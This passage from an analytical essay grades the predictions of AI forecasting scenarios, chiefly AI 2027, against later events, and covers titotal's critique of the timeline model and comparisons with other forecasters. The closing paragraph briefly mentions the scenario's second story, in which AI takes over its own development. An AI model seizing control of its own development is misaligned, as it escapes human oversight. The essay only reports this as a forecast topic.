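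Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point. The team wrote the scenario before METR published its study of how AI affected programmers, and the team's estimate for early 2025 was too high. Lifland explained the figure differently, saying progress had been 17% *slower* than predicted, which would mean a pace of 83%. This is hard to reconcile with the August regrading, which describes the pace on this measure as much lower than on the others.

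By November, Lifland and colleagues instead put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change reflects real progress over nine months, but they had also replaced their own best guess with METR's uncertain estimate for one company, Anthropic. The scenario's most important prediction for 2026 therefore looks accurate, but the evidence could still change.

### Outside graders

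*Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially all of the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken about six months in reality, a pace of a little over 80%. These were the easiest predictions to get right, since the scenario had come out only that April.

*AI 2027 Tracker* covers more. Its author, who works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI Futures Project, followed 53 predictions for about a year:

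| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker's headline figure, 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. All three figures are correct, so readers need to know how a grader treated undecided cases before comparing scenarios' success rates.

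The tracker is also not fully independent. AI agents gather the evidence, and the author approves each change of status and calibrates the grades partly against the AI Futures Project's own grading. An error in that grading could therefore carry over to the tracker's grades.

### titotal and the timeline model

A scenario can match events even if the model behind its dates is wrong. The most detailed technical criticism of AI 2027's timeline model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025). The model had only about 300 lines of code, which titotal did not consider a fault in itself.

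According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerned a growth curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months in total, so the time horizon would become infinite in 50 months, whether it started at one minute or one week. If each doubling took only 5% less time, this would take 100 months. A small assumption about the curve's shape can therefore matter more than any measurement of current AI. *The practical value of flawed models* also describes the assumption of ever-faster doublings as suspicious, and reports setting its probability to almost zero when running the code.

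Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and had already released an updated model. titotal thought the update answered some objections but left most unanswered. The *AI 2027* team accepted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" one available. They said publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning behind their dates, as titotal had done. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or to fit existing data, before anyone used it to make decisions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traced much of the dispute to how closely a model must match past data, and argued that titotal sometimes set too strict a standard.

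Later events support titotal's doubts about the model. When the team rebuilt it in December 2025, its forecast date for full coding automation became several years later, mostly because the modelling had changed. The rebuilt model did not predict the acceleration that the team inferred in November 2026. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while he gives the original model's output as December 2028, and in August 2026 he thought his later date looked better.

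By November, however, Lifland and his colleagues expected that in 2027 an AI could replace human AI *researchers*, which is a higher standard. Anyone who took titotal's critique as a reason to plan for much later dates would now have to reconsider. The critique had shown that the model could not justify an early date, not that the date was wrong.

The evidence on the disputed curve is less clear. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Doublings that keep getting faster would produce such a change. But METR had revised its measurements, and the new models continued a fast trend that began in 2024, so a constant but shorter doubling time could also explain the data.

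### Compared with whom?

A pace of 75% sounds mediocre until one looks at other forecasts. Todd's October 2026 comparison covers roughly the same period:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
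| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

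Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most. The mathematics forecast in the last row is the median from a survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and Todd gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In general, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

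Forecasters underestimated some developments, but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December 2025, but the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

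Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but this judgment relies on the 70–90% figure from the authors' own regrading, so it isn't independent confirmation of that figure. The authors' median dates were later than the story's. Judged by those dates, the authors were less aggressive than the story, and perhaps too cautious.

The matches should also be treated with caution because AI progressed faster than most people expected, so a scenario of very fast progress was bound to compare well. Revenue, test scores and time horizons all rise when models improve, so predicting several of them correctly is closer to making one correct prediction than several.

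### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's earlier essay is a harder test because it covers five years and dates from before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its 35 predictions for the first three:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
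| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The review's own totals for the last two categories are 8 and 6, which leaves two predictions unaccounted for. As one would expect, predictions about later years were less accurate, but three small groups of predictions are too little data to measure how quickly accuracy falls.

The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. Many of the claims leave room for judgment. For example, one 2024 prediction was that companies would spend their money on adapting existing models instead of training new or bigger ones. Companies did a great deal of both, so the grade depends on how literally one reads the prediction.

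The errors that Astral Codex Ten lists fall into different dimensions, although the review doesn't sort its results that way. On capability, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. On external governance, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. On AI's effects on society, he predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Three errors are too few to show which dimension he forecast most accurately.

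Reviews of how Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did over the whole period have been enthusiastic. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". But reviewers went back to the essay because it had done well, and few people check the scenarios from 2021 that were forgotten. Its record is therefore good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster, but weaker evidence that scenarios in general are accurate.

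### What GO-Science had to rewrite

GO-Science published no dated claims to grade, but its revisions between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of how events had moved. The clearest change is at the lower end of capability. In "AI Disappoints", one of the 2023 scenarios, AI improved only somewhat by 2030. In the 2026 edition, even the lowest capability score means AI much better than that of 2026. By then, the range no longer included a future that the first edition had treated as a serious possibility for 2030.

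GO-Science also had to allow for China's lead in open models and for DeepSeek's much cheaper training.

Other revisions, such as separating adoption from job losses and adding Augmented Growth, are weak evidence about accuracy, because neither means that an earlier scenario had failed. The new scale starts from the present, so it doesn't show how far the lower end has risen. An official comparing the two editions would need to use the descriptions of AI rather than the labels, since low and high capability no longer refer to the same systems.

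### Capability or governance?

*AI 2027 Tracker* judges that the AI 2027 scenario did better on risks and governance than on capability. It assessed most capability predictions as behind schedule in spring 2026, and predictions about safety, security and the relationship between AI companies and the US military as on time or early.

The main example does not support this well. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before a model in the story gains similar skills. The tracker counts this as a risk arriving early, but finding flaws is also a capability, so the example could equally count as a capability arriving early. The scenario's timing was also off by about a year, though the tracker's headline figure counts "ahead" as a success.

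By contrast, the authors' August regrading found that the predictions about coding had held up well but some about governance had not. China had not merged its AI projects, and American companies had not reached the predicted level of security.

Capability predictions can also be checked more precisely than governance predictions. They often have numbers, so graders notice when a score is ten points short. Governance predictions are mostly descriptions, and a grader can call closer ties between companies and the military "on track" without saying how close they should be by now. A fair comparison would need governance predictions as exact as the capability ones, such as how many audits a regulator will have carried out by a given date. The available gradings contain too few of these to show whether capability or governance predictions were more accurate.

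A commenter on Second Thoughts noticed a larger gap in the record, which is that the grades so far cover only the first of the two stories in *AI 2027*. In that story, AI improves quickly but the world stays recognisable. In the second, which begins in early 2027, AI takes over its own development. The theft of an American model, the superhuman coder and the committee's vote all fall between January and October 2027, so none of them has been graded.
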